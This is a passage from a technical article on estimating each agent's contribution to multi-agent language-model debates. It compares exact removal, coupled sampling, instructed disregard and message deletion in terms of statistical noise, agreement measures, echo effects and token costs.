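Suppose that removing an agent turns 10% of the answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 5 points, and correctness changes on 15% of the questions. If each question counts as −1, +1 or 0, the variance per question is $0.15-0.05^2=0.1475$. With 200 questions, the standard error of the removal effect is

$$\sqrt{0.1475/200}\approx 0.027,$$

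or 2.7 points. A measured effect of −5 points would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −10.3 to +0.3, which includes zero.

An experiment that detects this effect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, needs

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.1475}{0.05^2}\approx 460$$

questions. With 200 questions it would succeed about 45% of the time. For an effect of 2 points, with the same share of changed answers, the requirement rises to about 2,900 questions. Comparing the same questions in both versions helps a lot. If the two groups answered separate sets of questions and scored 80% and 75%, each set would need about 1,100.

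Some answers would change even if no agent were removed, because two runs of the full group also differ. Suppose they differ on 10% of the questions and the reduced group is equally variable. Run-to-run randomness then accounts for 0.10 of the variance of 0.1475, and the remaining 0.0475 comes from real differences between questions. Running both versions three times divides only the run-to-run variance by three, which lowers the standard error from 2.7 to 2.0 points. Using the same number of runs on 600 different questions would lower it to 1.6. Adding questions is therefore better than repeating runs, as long as more questions are available and the aim is to measure average accuracy.

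An auditor examining one decision has to run both the full group and the reduced group on it many times. If the full group gives a certain answer in 7 of 10 runs and the reduced group gives it in 4 of 10, the difference could easily be due to chance. Detecting a real fall from 70% to 40% with 80% power takes about 40 runs of each group.

Published error bars don't always show how noisy a removal effect is. Cui and colleagues report error bars of about 2.5 to 5 points on their accuracies, which they describe as standard deviations over the five seeds. These apply to each score separately, but the error of a removal effect depends on how often the group with the agent and the group without it differ on the same question. It is also unclear what the error bars measure. Every accuracy in the comparison of group sizes is, after rounding, a whole multiple of 1/222, and averages over five runs of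 100 or 200 questions would land on such values only about a fifth of the time.

### Running both versions with the same random numbers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler then draws one at random. Two runs can therefore differ because an agent is missing from one of them or because the sampler happened to draw differently. A developer can reduce the differences due to chance by giving both runs the same random numbers, which is called coupling.

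Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max method. If token $k$ has probability $p_k$, the sampler adds a random number $u_k$ from a particular bell-shaped distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks

$$\arg\max_k\,\big(\log p_k + u_k\big).$$

This draws each token with the right probability, and all the randomness is in the numbers $u_k$. If a second, coupled run uses the same numbers, only a change in the probabilities can change the choice. In the paper's example, token A has probability 0.6, token B has 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, the coupled run must pick A again because A has become more likely. Across all draws, two independent runs with these probabilities would pick different tokens 46% of the time, compared with 10% for coupled runs.

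Storing a random number for every token in the vocabulary would take a lot of space, so Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the numbers later. In a debate, one seed for the whole run would not be enough, because removing an agent would shift the random numbers that every later agent receives. A separate seed for each question, agent and round avoids this.

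Coupling weakens as the texts diverge. Chatzi and colleagues had a small model write a story about Captain Lyra, changed her name to Maeve after the first sentence, and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The new story began with the same words but ended with Maeve getting her lost love back, whereas Lyra had lost everything. Over 4,000 edited replies, coupled versions stayed closer to the originals than independent ones did. Removing all of an agent's messages is a much bigger edit than changing a name, so coupled debates probably diverge sooner.

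Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, measured how much coupling saves when comparing models. For a fixed question, if $r$ and $r'$ are the two models' scores,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{independent}}(r-r')=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{coupled}}(r-r')+2\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{coupled}}(r,r').$$

Coupling therefore reduces the noise if the same random numbers tend to make both models right or both wrong. In experiments on standard tests of knowledge, maths and programming, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%. Those experiments compared different models answering the same prompts, which is easier than comparing two groups whose prompts differ after the first round. In the example with 200 questions, even perfect coupling could only reduce the standard error from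 2.7 to 1.5 points, because it does not affect the variation between questions.

Coupling leaves the average scores unchanged, so it does not bias the removal effect on accuracy, but it does change how often the two versions differ. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that a model's win rate in direct comparisons can depend on whether the runs are coupled, even with unlimited samples. A developer who reports how many answers changed after a removal should therefore say whether the runs were coupled.

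Coupling also lets an auditor ask what the reduced group would have answered on this occasion, with the same random numbers. A fresh re-run shows only what the group tends to answer. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "counterfactual" only for the same-numbers case. Its method works even if nobody saved the random numbers. It draws numbers that would have made the model produce exactly the observed text, then reuses them to generate text with the change in place.

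The answer to this second question depends partly on the choice of sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two samplers can have identical probabilities and still give different counterfactuals, and no experiment on the outputs can show which is right. The Gumbel-max sampler also favours the original text, because token-level counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model originally produced (*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, 2025). If the sampler picked token A over token B with probability 0.6 and the two then become equally likely, a coupled run picks A again with probability 5/6 instead of 1/2. This bias averages out over many original runs, but in a single case it makes "no change" more likely.

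All of this requires control of the sampler or access to the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, and both teams used models that they could run themselves. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually return only text. Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute, since Lu and colleagues did so through a hosted service and their repeated runs still differed. At that setting the model should always choose the most probable token, so there is no sampling noise to share and the differences must come from elsewhere. They may come from small numerical variations on the servers, or from the limit of 600 seconds per task, which a slow reply can exhaust.

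### Comparing an estimate with the re-run

Measures of how well a low-compute estimate matches exact removal can give very different impressions of the same data. The table shows nine effects from Cui and colleagues, in percentage points, of removing a strong agent from groups of three to five. The estimates come from instructed disregard.

| Task | Agents | Exact removal | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
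| Maths | 3 | −0.4 | +5.0 |
| Maths | 4 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| Maths | 5 | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| Multiple choice | 3 | −9.9 | −14.0 |
| Multiple choice | 4 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Multiple choice | 5 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Biographies | 3 | −12.7 | −3.6 |
| Biographies | 4 | −5.4 | −1.8 |
| Biographies | 5 | +4.5 | −1.8 |

Sign agreement, the measure that Cui and colleagues highlight in their tables, is the share of cases in which both effects point the same way. In this table, it is six out of nine. It counts −12.7 and −3.6 as a match but −0.4 and +1.4 as an error, although the second pair is much closer. The signs also often agree by chance, because both effects subtract the same full-group score. If that score happens to be too high, both effects will look negative. With three equally noisy scores and no real effect, the signs agree two thirds of the time, the same rate as in the table. Using separate full-group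 runs for the two effects would lower this chance level to one half.

Spearman's rank correlation for the nine pairs is 0.68. It is useful for choosing which agent to drop, but it ignores the size of the effects and can easily be high by chance in a small group. If four agents are ranked at random, the correlation has a one-in-six chance of being 0.8 or more.

The size of the errors matters for $R^2$ against the identity line, the line on which estimate and exact result are equal:

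$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the exact result, $\hat y_i$ the estimate and $\bar y$ the average exact result. A perfect estimate scores 1. Giving every case the average exact result scores 0, and anything worse is negative. For the table, $R^2$ is about 0.06, so these estimates are barely more accurate than giving all nine cases the same effect of −4.1.

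A high rank correlation can accompany a very negative $R^2$. If four groups' actual scores are 10, 12, 14 and 16, and the estimates are 50, 52, 54 and 56, the order is perfect but $R^2$ is −319. Lu and colleagues obtained values as low as −2,551 for judge predictions, in a setting where all the groups' actual scores were close to zero. $R^2$ can also be high while rank correlation is low, if the groups' scores fall into two clear clusters. On LiveCodeBench, every group without the Coder scores zero, so estimates that reflect whether the Coder is present can have a high $R^2$ without distinguishing between the other agents.

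A Bland–Altman plot shows the difference between the two methods for each case, plotted against their average. It has lines at the mean difference and at the limits of agreement, which are 1.96 standard deviations above and below the mean difference. About 95% of the points will normally fall inside these limits however bad the estimate is, because the limits are calculated from the same differences. Cui and colleagues take it as confirmation that their points fall inside the limits, but this doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. The distance between the limits is more useful. For the nine pairs in the table, the estimate is on average 1.6 points higher than the exact effect, and the limits are −7.6 and +10.8. With errors this large, the estimate cannot reliably detect a removal effect of 5 points.

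Per-question agreement is the share of questions on which the estimate and the re-run give the same result. It suits an auditor best, and it exposes errors that cancel out in the average. It needs a baseline, because if the reduced group fails 85% of the tasks, predicting failure every time gives 85% agreement. Reporting false successes and false failures separately reveals this kind of guessing.

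### How well re-runs match each other

An estimate shouldn't be expected to match a re-run more closely than a second re-run does, unless the estimate is less noisy. On PlanCraft, the crafting benchmark, Lu and colleagues repeated exact removal and compared the coalitions' scores between repeats. The Spearman correlation was only 0.76 to 0.86, so a method that needs less compute and reaches 0.80 there ranks the coalitions about as well as running everything again would.

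An estimate could correlate with a re-run at slightly above 0.86, because 0.86 is the correlation between two re-runs that both contain noise. One that matched the true average scores would correlate with a single re-run at roughly the square root of the correlation between two re-runs, or 0.87 to 0.93. (This rule is exact for ordinary correlations with independent errors and approximate for ranks.) Averaging several re-runs makes the reference less noisy. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, two separate averages of three runs each would correlate at about 0.90 to 0.95.

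These numbers are for whole coalitions on one benchmark, and coalitions differ a lot in performance. The effects of removing single agents are harder to rank, because each is a difference between two noisy scores and many are close to zero. The ceiling for ranking agents by leave-one-out is therefore probably lower. A developer can measure it by repeating the exact removals and correlating the two sets of effects.

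## Asking the remaining agents to disregard a colleague

After the full group has finished its debate, a developer asks each remaining agent to answer again while ignoring one colleague, then counts the new votes. This replaces a second debate with one more question to each agent. Cui and colleagues published the method in May 2025 as IntrospecLOO, short for introspective leave-one-out. It requires only the agents' saved conversations and the ability to send each agent another prompt.

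### The extra round

Suppose Alex, Bob, Chris and David have finished a debate, and the developer wants to know David's removal effect. David receives no further prompt. The other three keep their conversations, which contain the question, their own replies and everything they have read, including David's messages. The developer asks each of them to "please rethink this question by disregarding the response from Agent David" and give an updated answer in the usual format. A majority vote over the three new answers gives the reduced group's estimated result. Subtracting the full group's result from this estimate gives the estimated removal effect.

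To test Chris next, the developer should go back to the end of the original debate, so that the agents don't also see the request to disregard David. Each removal starts from the same saved record.

The published prompt doesn't include the colleagues' last replies. In a three-round debate, Bob has read the others' first and second answers by the time he gives his third. When he reconsiders the question in the extra round, he still hasn't seen their third answers.

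### What the extra round costs

With $N$ agents, replies of $R$ tokens and a request of $C$ tokens, Cui and colleagues put the cost of testing one agent at

$$(N-1)(C+R).$$

For large groups this grows as $O(RN)$, whereas their formula for a re-run grows as $O(RTN^2)$ with $T$ rounds. In the earlier example of four agents, three rounds, a 200-token question and 300-token replies, a 60-token request gives $3\times360=1{,}080$ tokens, against 6,900 for the re-run. If the developer also passed each agent its two colleagues' last replies, the total would be 2,880 tokens and would grow with the square of the group's size.

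These counts include each text only once per reader. If the system sends the whole conversation with every call, each agent's prompt in the extra round contains the question, three replies of its own, six replies from colleagues and the request, which comes to 2,960 tokens. Adding the 300-token answer and multiplying by three agents gives 9,780 tokens, compared with 12,600 for the re-run. The saving has shrunk from 84% to 22%. In general, the cost with history is

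$$(N-1)\big(Q+R\,[\,T+(N-1)(T-1)\,]+C+R\big),$$

where $Q$ is the length of the question. This again grows as $O(RTN^2)$. For large groups a re-run uses about $T/2$ times as many tokens, or 1.5 times with three rounds.

The price falls by more than the token count because nearly all of the extra round's tokens are repeated input. Providers can cache a prompt's opening, which means storing its processed form and charging less when the same opening is sent again. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the web page for the company's most capable model, a million tokens cost $10 as new input, $1 as cached input and $50 as output in September 2026. In the extra round, 2,600 of each agent's 2,960 input tokens were already in its previous prompt. The re-run can also cache its own earlier prompts, but each agent has to read 2,000 new tokens and write 900.

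| Way of counting, per question and removal | Exact removal | Disregard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, each text once per reader | 6,900 | 1,080 | 6.4 |
| Tokens, history sent with every call | 12,600 | 9,780 | 1.3 |
| Price without caching | 23.4 cents | 13.4 cents | 1.7 |
| Price with caching | 19.9 cents | 6.4 cents | 3.1 |

OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens written to the cache, but applying that rate to all the new input still leaves the last ratio at about 3.2. The ratio stays close to 3 because each agent writes three replies in a re-run but only one in the extra round, and output is the expensive part. Models that write long hidden reasoning before each reply would bring the ratio even closer to the number of rounds. A re-run that reuses the agents' first answers costs 14.8 cents, which lowers the ratio to 2.3.

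Either method also needs the original debate, which costs about 29 cents per question with caching. Testing all four agents on 200 questions with five repeats then costs about $1,090 by exact removal and $545 by instructed disregard. OpenAI lists the smaller GPT-6 Sol at a fifth of these rates, so the experiment would cost about $217 or $109. Instructed disregard roughly halves the bill, which is a useful saving but much smaller than the formulas imply.

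### Results on models from 2023

Cui and colleagues tested the method on groups of three to five agents, using models that were already old in 2025. The strong agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and the weak ones on Baichuan2-7B, a small open model. The questions were 200 grade-school maths problems (GSM), 200 multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and 100 requests for biographies of computer scientists. GPT-3.5 marked the biographies against reference facts.

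One set of experiments kept a single weak agent and varied the size of the group. Another used groups of four and varied how many of the agents were weak. The table gives five of the group results as percentages correct.

| Group and agent removed | Full group | Exact removal | Disregard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 3 strong and 1 weak, strong removed | 67.1 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| GSM, 2 strong and 1 weak, strong removed | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
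| GSM, 2 strong and 1 weak, weak removed | 76.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| GSM, 1 strong and 3 weak, strong removed | 56.8 | 32.0 | 46.8 |
| MMLU, 2 strong and 2 weak, strong removed | 59.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the two methods generally give close results. The first and last rows fit this conclusion. In the fourth row, the estimate misses 15 points of a 25-point loss. In the small maths group, the score after disregard is 81.1 whichever agent the others ignore, but the scores after exact removal differ by almost six points between the strong agent and the weak one.

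Across the experiments on group size, the estimated effect on the group has the same sign as the exact effect in six of nine cases when a strong agent leaves and in eight of nine when the weak agent leaves. In the remaining weak-agent case, the exact effect is −4.0 and the estimate is zero. In the groups of four with other mixtures, the signs match in seven of nine cases for a strong agent and four of nine for a weak one. Overall, the signs match in 25 of 36 cases, or 69%, barely above the chance level of two thirds.

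The estimate moved in the same direction as exact removal in all twelve cases where removal changed the group's score by at least five points, but in only 13 of the other 24. The method therefore looks usable for spotting large effects on the group's score, but close to useless for telling the direction of small ones, many of which are probably noise.

The estimates are also much closer in size to the exact effects for weak agents. $R^2$ against the identity line is 0.74 for the nine weak agents, compared with about 0.06 for the nine strong agents removed in the group-size experiments. The estimates for weak agents are on average 0.8 points above the exact effects. The match may be closer because a weak agent persuades fewer colleagues, so less of its influence remains in their messages after the debate.

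### What the Bland–Altman plots can show

Cui and colleagues' Bland–Altman plots add little evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the limits of agreement widen to fit whatever errors the method makes. Reversing the sign of every estimate for the nine strong agents in the group-size experiments, which turns predicted losses into gains and vice versa, widens the limits from −7.6 and +10.8 points to −11.3 and +24.7, but all nine errors still fall within them.

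The published scores don't always pass even this check. Removing a strong agent from the groups of four gives 48 comparisons, counting both the group's score and the scores of its remaining members. Their limits of agreement are −8.4 and +11.6, and five of the 48 errors fall outside them, about twice as many as expected if the errors were normally distributed. Four of the five come from the maths group with one strong and three weak agents.

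### Votes, members and answers behind the averages

When an agent is removed, the group loses its vote, and the remaining agents may answer differently. A developer can measure the effect of the lost vote without any model calls by striking it from the original debate and recounting. Cui and colleagues don't report such a recount, but their scores for the individual agents suggest that the lost vote alone would account for much of the apparent success.

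In the maths group with one strong agent, the three weak agents averaged 48.5% in the full debate. When they debated without the strong agent, they averaged 32.1%, about the same as weak agents in an all-weak group. When the developer told them to disregard the strong agent, they averaged 46.1%. The instruction reproduced 2.4 points of the 16.3-point fall, or about 15%. The group's estimated loss was larger, at 10.0 points, probably because the strong agent's vote had lifted the full group to 56.8%. Without that vote, three agents that are each right about 48% of the time would score near 48% as a group if they tend to agree.

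The close match in the last row of the table has a similar explanation. Removing one of the two strong agents leaves the other with two weak ones, and the group's score falls by about 27 points under both methods. The remaining strong agent's own accuracy falls from 61.3% to 56.8% in the re-run, but to 47.7% when it is asked to disregard its colleague, a drop about three times as large. The group scores still match because the weak agents hold two of the three votes.

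Individual scores also allow a fairer test. In each of the nine groups of the group-size experiments, the second agent, a strong one, was asked both to disregard the first agent, also strong, and to disregard the weak agent. Any general effect of thinking once more should be similar in both cases, so subtracting one score from the other largely removes it. The subtraction also cancels the full group's score. In the re-runs, the second agent scored on average 5.0 points higher without the weak agent than without the strong one. When it was asked to disregard them instead, the difference was 2.3 points. The gap between these averages, 2.8 points before rounding, has a standard error of about 1.3 across the nine groups, so it could still be chance. But it is consistent with the much clearer shortfall among the weak agents.

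The comparison also suggests that an extra round can change an agent's accuracy by itself. In the smallest maths group, the second agent scored 78.8% at the end of the full debate, 81.1% after disregarding the strong agent, and 81.5% after disregarding the weak one. It seems to have gained from another attempt at the problem, more or less regardless of which agent it ignored. An agent might equally lose accuracy by reconsidering.

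Matching averages are even weaker evidence that individual answers match. In the first row of the table, exact removal and disregard both give 62.2%. The two could be right on exactly the same questions. They could also both be right on only 24.4% of the questions, the smallest possible overlap, with exactly one of them right on each of the rest. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on only 53% of the questions. The true agreement is surely higher, because easy questions are easy for both, but Cui and colleagues don't report it. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular decision would have changed therefore has no published accuracy figure to rely on.

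Their case study shows how the answers can diverge. It uses the earlier question about drawing four white and four black balls in alternating colours, where the correct answer is option D, 1/35. Bob chose D at the end of the full debate, citing Alex's solution, and chose D again in the re-run without David. But when asked to disregard David, Bob switched to option A, 1/8, "as per Agent Chris's solution". Chris had answered D in both rounds of discussion. Bob had attributed 1/8 to Chris two replies earlier and had since abandoned that figure.

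Nothing in this exchange suggests that David's influence was removed. The model may have treated the request to rethink as a sign that its last answer was wrong. It may also have treated the mention of David as a sign that his answer, D, was wrong. Either interpretation would push agents away from correct answers they shared with the ignored colleague, which might also explain the excessive drop for the strong agent in the mixed multiple-choice group.

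### Echoes of the absent agent

Even an agent that followed the request could give the wrong estimate, because the ignored colleague may already have changed what the other agents wrote. Suppose agents A and B first answer 48 to a maths problem, and C answers 52 and explains why. In the second round, A accepts C's argument and restates it, but B isn't yet convinced. In the third round, B reads A's version and changes its answer too.

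| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 48 | 48 | 52 |
| Second round | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Third round | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| After the request to disregard C | 52 | 52 | absent |
| Re-run without C | 48 | 48 | absent |

When the developer asks B to disregard C, B can ignore everything C wrote and still find the argument for 52 in A's message, and A still has it in its own earlier reply. Both keep their answer, so the estimated effect of removing C is zero. But if neither would have found the argument alone, re-running the group without C returns 48, which means C determined the result.

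The two methods measure different quantities here. Let $c$ stand for C's messages and $m_c$ for the rest of the record, including the agents' own earlier replies, as it turned out with C present. Let $m_\varnothing$ be the record that would have arisen without C, and let $s$ be the score of the final answer given both parts. The total effect of removing C is

$$s(\varnothing,m_\varnothing)-s(c,m_c),$$

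and the direct effect is

$$s(\varnothing,m_c)-s(c,m_c).$$

The total effect changes both C's messages and everything that followed from them. The direct effect removes C's messages from the last step but keeps the others' messages as they were. The difference between them,

$$s(\varnothing,m_\varnothing)-s(\varnothing,m_c),$$

is the part that travels through colleagues. If the score is 1 when the group answers 52 and 0 otherwise, the total effect in the example is −1, the direct effect is 0, and the part that travels through A and B is −1.

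Exact removal measures the total effect, while instructed disregard is meant to measure the direct effect. It does so only if the model can ignore text that is still in its prompt, which is doubtful in general, and if the extra round changes nothing else. The shortfall for the weak maths agents could come from echoes, from a failure to ignore the strong agent, or from both. Cui and colleagues' experiments can't separate these causes, because an agent gives the same answer whether it repeats a solution from its own notes or rereads the message it was told to disregard.

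An echo can also make the direct effect larger than the total effect. Suppose A stopped working on its own idea because C's looked better. Without C, A would have carried on and perhaps reached the right answer another way. Re-running the group without C allows for this, but asking B to disregard C leaves B with a record in which A never finished, so the estimate overstates C's importance.

### How strong echoes are likely to be

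*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect agents to echo one another's answers strongly. The researchers tested three open models with eight to ten billion parameters on 2,400 questions, with three copies of one model in each debate. In the control, the same agents revised their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's replies. In a subset run for twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% of the groups that revised alone. After a debate like that, an agent told to ignore one colleague can still read the shared answer in many other replies.

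The copies in the agent's own replies may be the hardest of these to disregard. Batra and colleagues relabelled a disagreeing colleague's message as the model's own previous opinion, without changing its text. This multiplied the odds the model gave to the message's answer, relative to the competing answer, by about 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. Moving the message to another place in the prompt changed the odds by around 3% or less. So once A has restated C's argument, the restatement may influence A more than C's original message does, and a request to disregard only C doesn't cover it.

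Most of a message's influence also comes from its reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning without the final answer shifted the model's preference by 1.31 units on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.59 for the answer alone. An agent that repeats another agent's argument can therefore pass on much of the argument's influence, even without crediting the source or stating a conclusion.

These tests used small models and a single debate format, and none included an instruction to disregard another agent. They show that the conditions for echoes are common, but they don't measure how many points of error an echo adds to an estimate.

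### When the direct and total effects coincide

The two effects are equal if the rest of the record would have been the same without the agent. The simplest case is a group whose workers report to one final agent and never read each other's messages. If three specialists each send a finding to a summariser, removing the first specialist does not change what the other two write. Only the summariser reads the first specialist's finding, so only the summariser needs to be asked to disregard it. The request should come before the summariser drafts an answer, because the draft would already reflect that finding.

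A debate with a single exchange comes close to this. The agents' first answers don't depend on each other, so the disregarded agent can influence the others only through what they read next. But IntrospecLOO adds its request after they have revised, when each agent's conversation already contains a revised answer that the disregarded agent may have influenced. Putting the request into the exchange itself would avoid that.

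In longer debates, the effects can still coincide if nobody took anything from the agent. A developer can screen for this without running the models again, by looking for colleagues who moved towards the agent's answer after reading it. The check is imperfect, because a colleague might have made that move anyway, or might adopt part of an argument without changing its answer. Still, an estimate for an agent whose answer others later adopted deserves little trust. The clearest example is a lone dissenter who wins. This can have happened in at most about a quarter of the groups studied by Batra and colleagues that began split two to one and ended unanimous, since the first majority won in 73% to 83% of those cases.

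### Possible repairs

One could also name the borrowed messages and ask B to disregard A's second reply as well as C. This works in the example, where B is left with two first answers of 48 and its own doubts, and probably returns to 48. A would likewise have to be asked to disregard its own second and third replies.

It is hard to decide which messages the request should name. The agents' own attributions are a weak guide, as Bob's account of Chris's solution shows. A strict rule would treat a message as suspect whenever its author had already read C. In a debate where everyone reads everyone, that rule covers every message after the first round, so applying it means asking the agents to ignore the whole discussion. This also discards the corrections that A and B would have made without C. The original estimate kept too much of C's influence, but the new one removes too much of everybody's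 work.

At that point it is simpler not to send the discussion at all. The remaining agents' first answers are already on record, and C did not influence them. The developer can let these agents exchange those answers once, without C, and compare the resulting vote with the full group's recorded vote after its own first exchange. In the running cost example, this takes 4,200 tokens with history, compared with 9,780 for asking the agents to disregard C, and costs 7.3 cents with caching, compared with 6.4. It removes C's influence exactly if the debate has only one exchange. It misses the effects of later rounds, but Ferreira and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. For an ordinary debate, this seems to give the better estimate at almost the same price.

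A developer who suspects that A passed C's influence on to B can test this by changing A's second reply and rerunning only the later exchanges. *Introspecter*, a 2026 framework for diagnosing failed debates, supports this kind of counterfactual replay by letting the user alter an agent's state partway through and then simulating the rest of the debate again. If changing A's second reply back to 48 also returns B to 48, the influence reached B through A. The user still has to decide what A would have written without C, and the only direct way to find out is to run A again without C's message.

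None of these steps accounts for the effect of an extra attempt. To measure that, the developer needs a control round in which the agents rethink the question without being told to ignore anyone. Batra and colleagues used solitary revisions in a similar way, to separate the effect of discussion from that of more computation. Revising alone lowered Llama's accuracy, so the developer can't assume the extra attempt is harmless. One control round is enough for all the removals. In the example, it adds about 8.5 cents per question to the 25.4 cents for testing four agents.

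The control also makes the estimate easier to interpret because it separates three effects. Striking David's vote from the original debate gives the effect of losing a vote. Comparing that recount with the same three agents' votes in the control round gives the effect of another attempt, and comparing the control round with the disregard round gives the effect of naming David. If that last difference is near zero while the total estimate is large, as may well have been the case in the maths group with three weak agents, asking the agents to disregard David has added almost nothing to the recount, which needs no new model calls.

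## Deleting messages or inputs and repeating only the last step

A developer who doubts that a model can ignore part of its prompt can remove that part. In message deletion, the developer removes one agent's messages from the saved conversations, regenerates the remaining agents' last replies and compares the new vote with the old one. The same procedure works for a document, a search result or any other input.

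### What to cut and what to repeat

Suppose again that Alex, Bob, Chris and David have debated for three rounds, and the developer wants to estimate David's removal effect. The developer deletes David's first two replies from what the other three read before the last round, then has them write their third replies again. They never read David's third reply, so leaving out his vote is enough to remove its effect.

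The new replies replace the old last replies, whereas instructed disregard adds another round after them. An agent that adopted David's view only in its last reply therefore makes that decision again. But anything the other agents adopted from him earlier stays in the record. In the earlier example, A restated C's argument for 52 in the second round, and B accepted A's version in the third. Deleting C's messages returns B to the point where it had answered 48 twice, with A's restatement still in its prompt, so B may well switch to 52 again. Deletion therefore measures the direct effect on the last step, and unlike instructed disregard, it doesn't depend on the model's ability to ignore what it reads.

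Last replies also vary by chance, so the developer should repeat the last step with David's messages left in, as a control, and compare the other three agents' votes with and without them. If the control repeats the last step for all four agents, it can be used for all four removals.

Deleting text can leave traces, such as a heading with nothing under it, or a line in which Bob agrees with David after David's message has been removed. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 150 maths questions and a chain of three agents to compare deleting the first agent's message with replacing it with a fixed placeholder that contributed nothing. They found no detectable difference in the results (p = 0.92). However, messages in that chain only travel forwards, so nothing written before the cut could refer to the missing text, whereas debates contain many such references.

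The simplest case is a chain of two agents, one that thinks and one that solves. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's contribution in this chain by comparing the real outcome with one in which that agent is absent. According to Chen and colleagues, this means prompting the second agent again without the first one's message. No other agent could have passed the message on, so its direct and total effects are the same.

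### The cost, and the broken cache

With $N$ agents, $T$ rounds, a question of $Q$ tokens and replies of $R$ tokens, repeating the last step after a deletion takes

$$(N-1)\big(Q+(N-1)R(T-1)+R\big)$$

tokens if the system sends the whole history again. In the running cost example, each of the three agents reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300, which comes to 6,900. This equals the earlier figure for exact removal with each text counted once per reader, because both totals cover the same kinds of text: the question, the colleagues' replies and three replies by each agent itself.

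| Per question and removal | Tokens with history | Price without caching | Price with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | 12,600 | 23.4 cents | 19.9 cents |
| Instructed disregard | 9,780 | 13.4 cents | 6.4 cents |
| Message deletion | 6,900 | 10.5 cents | 7.5 to 9.2 cents |

Deleting a message or input uses fewer tokens than telling the model to disregard it, but costs more once the provider caches prompts. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, computes internal values called keys and values for every token and uses them when processing later tokens. As Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) explain in *AttriBoT*, these depend only on the tokens that came before. Two prompts can therefore share stored results only up to the first point where they differ.

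A request to disregard David comes at the end of the conversation, so everything before it stays in the cache. Deleting his first reply changes the text near the beginning, so the system must process everything after that point again. It can reuse 1,100 of each agent's 2,000 input tokens if his reply came last among the colleagues' first answers, but only 500 if it came first. This difference accounts for the price range in the table.

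It may seem that one could simply drop David's own entries from the cache and keep the rest. This would leave most of his influence in place, because the model computed the entries for all later tokens with David's text in view. Batra and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this shortcut. They blocked the position at which the model chooses its answer from attending to the messages of disagreeing colleagues, but left the text in between untouched. This removed only about 20% to 30% of the messages' effect. Blocking every position after the messages removed 80% of the effect in Qwen3.5-9B and all of it in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. (The measured shares for the last two were 132% and 117%, so the block moved the answer further than replacing the messages with neutral text did.)

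Qwen kept a fifth of the effect because 24 of its 32 layers carry earlier text forward in a running state instead of using ordinary attention. A developer can't remove a message from that state without running the model on the text again.

### How far a message moves its reader

The same experiments give the best available measurements of how deleting messages affects a single agent. Of Batra and colleagues' 2,400 questions, a third test knowledge and reasoning, a third test values and moral judgment, and a third test safety and refusal. For the 700 questions that have no reference answer, a changed answer shows influence but not whether the answer improved. The control is again the same agents revising alone.

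To measure influence on a finer scale than changed answers, they looked at the model's probabilities. Let $X$ be the agent's previous answer and $Y$ the answer of a colleague who disagrees. The adoption margin is

$$m=\log p(Y)-\log p(X).$$

The log-odds are zero when the agent assigns the two answers equal probability, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of the other agent's answer by about 2.7.

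The researchers then took prompts from the first exchange and built four versions of each. One had the colleagues' full messages, one had only their final answers, one had only their reasoning, and one had no messages. The table shows how far each of the first three moved the margin in Qwen3.5-9B, relative to the version with no messages.

| Questions | Full message | Answer only | Reasoning only |
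|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 0.59 | 1.31 |
| Knowledge | 2.86 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| Safety | 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Values | 1.97 | 0.60 | 1.39 |

Full messages multiplied the odds in favour of the colleague's answer by about seven. They influenced Gemma much more, with a full effect of 5.23. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect of the two parts in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. Because the agents wrote their first answers independently, these figures don't include any effect from agents repeating one another. However, the version without colleagues deletes all their messages at once, so the figures don't show the effect of removing one agent from the group.

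Deleting pieces of text one at a time can also give misleading estimates of their effects, as the message's two parts, the answer and the reasoning, show. In Qwen, their separate effects add up almost exactly to the effect of the whole message. In Gemma, the sum is 0.43 higher than the effect of the whole, and 1.77 higher on knowledge questions. The two parts' effects partly overlap there, so deleting one part while the other remains understates the deleted part's effect. In Llama, the sum is 0.69 lower than the effect of the whole because the parts reinforce each other, and deleting either one removes more than that part contributes alone.

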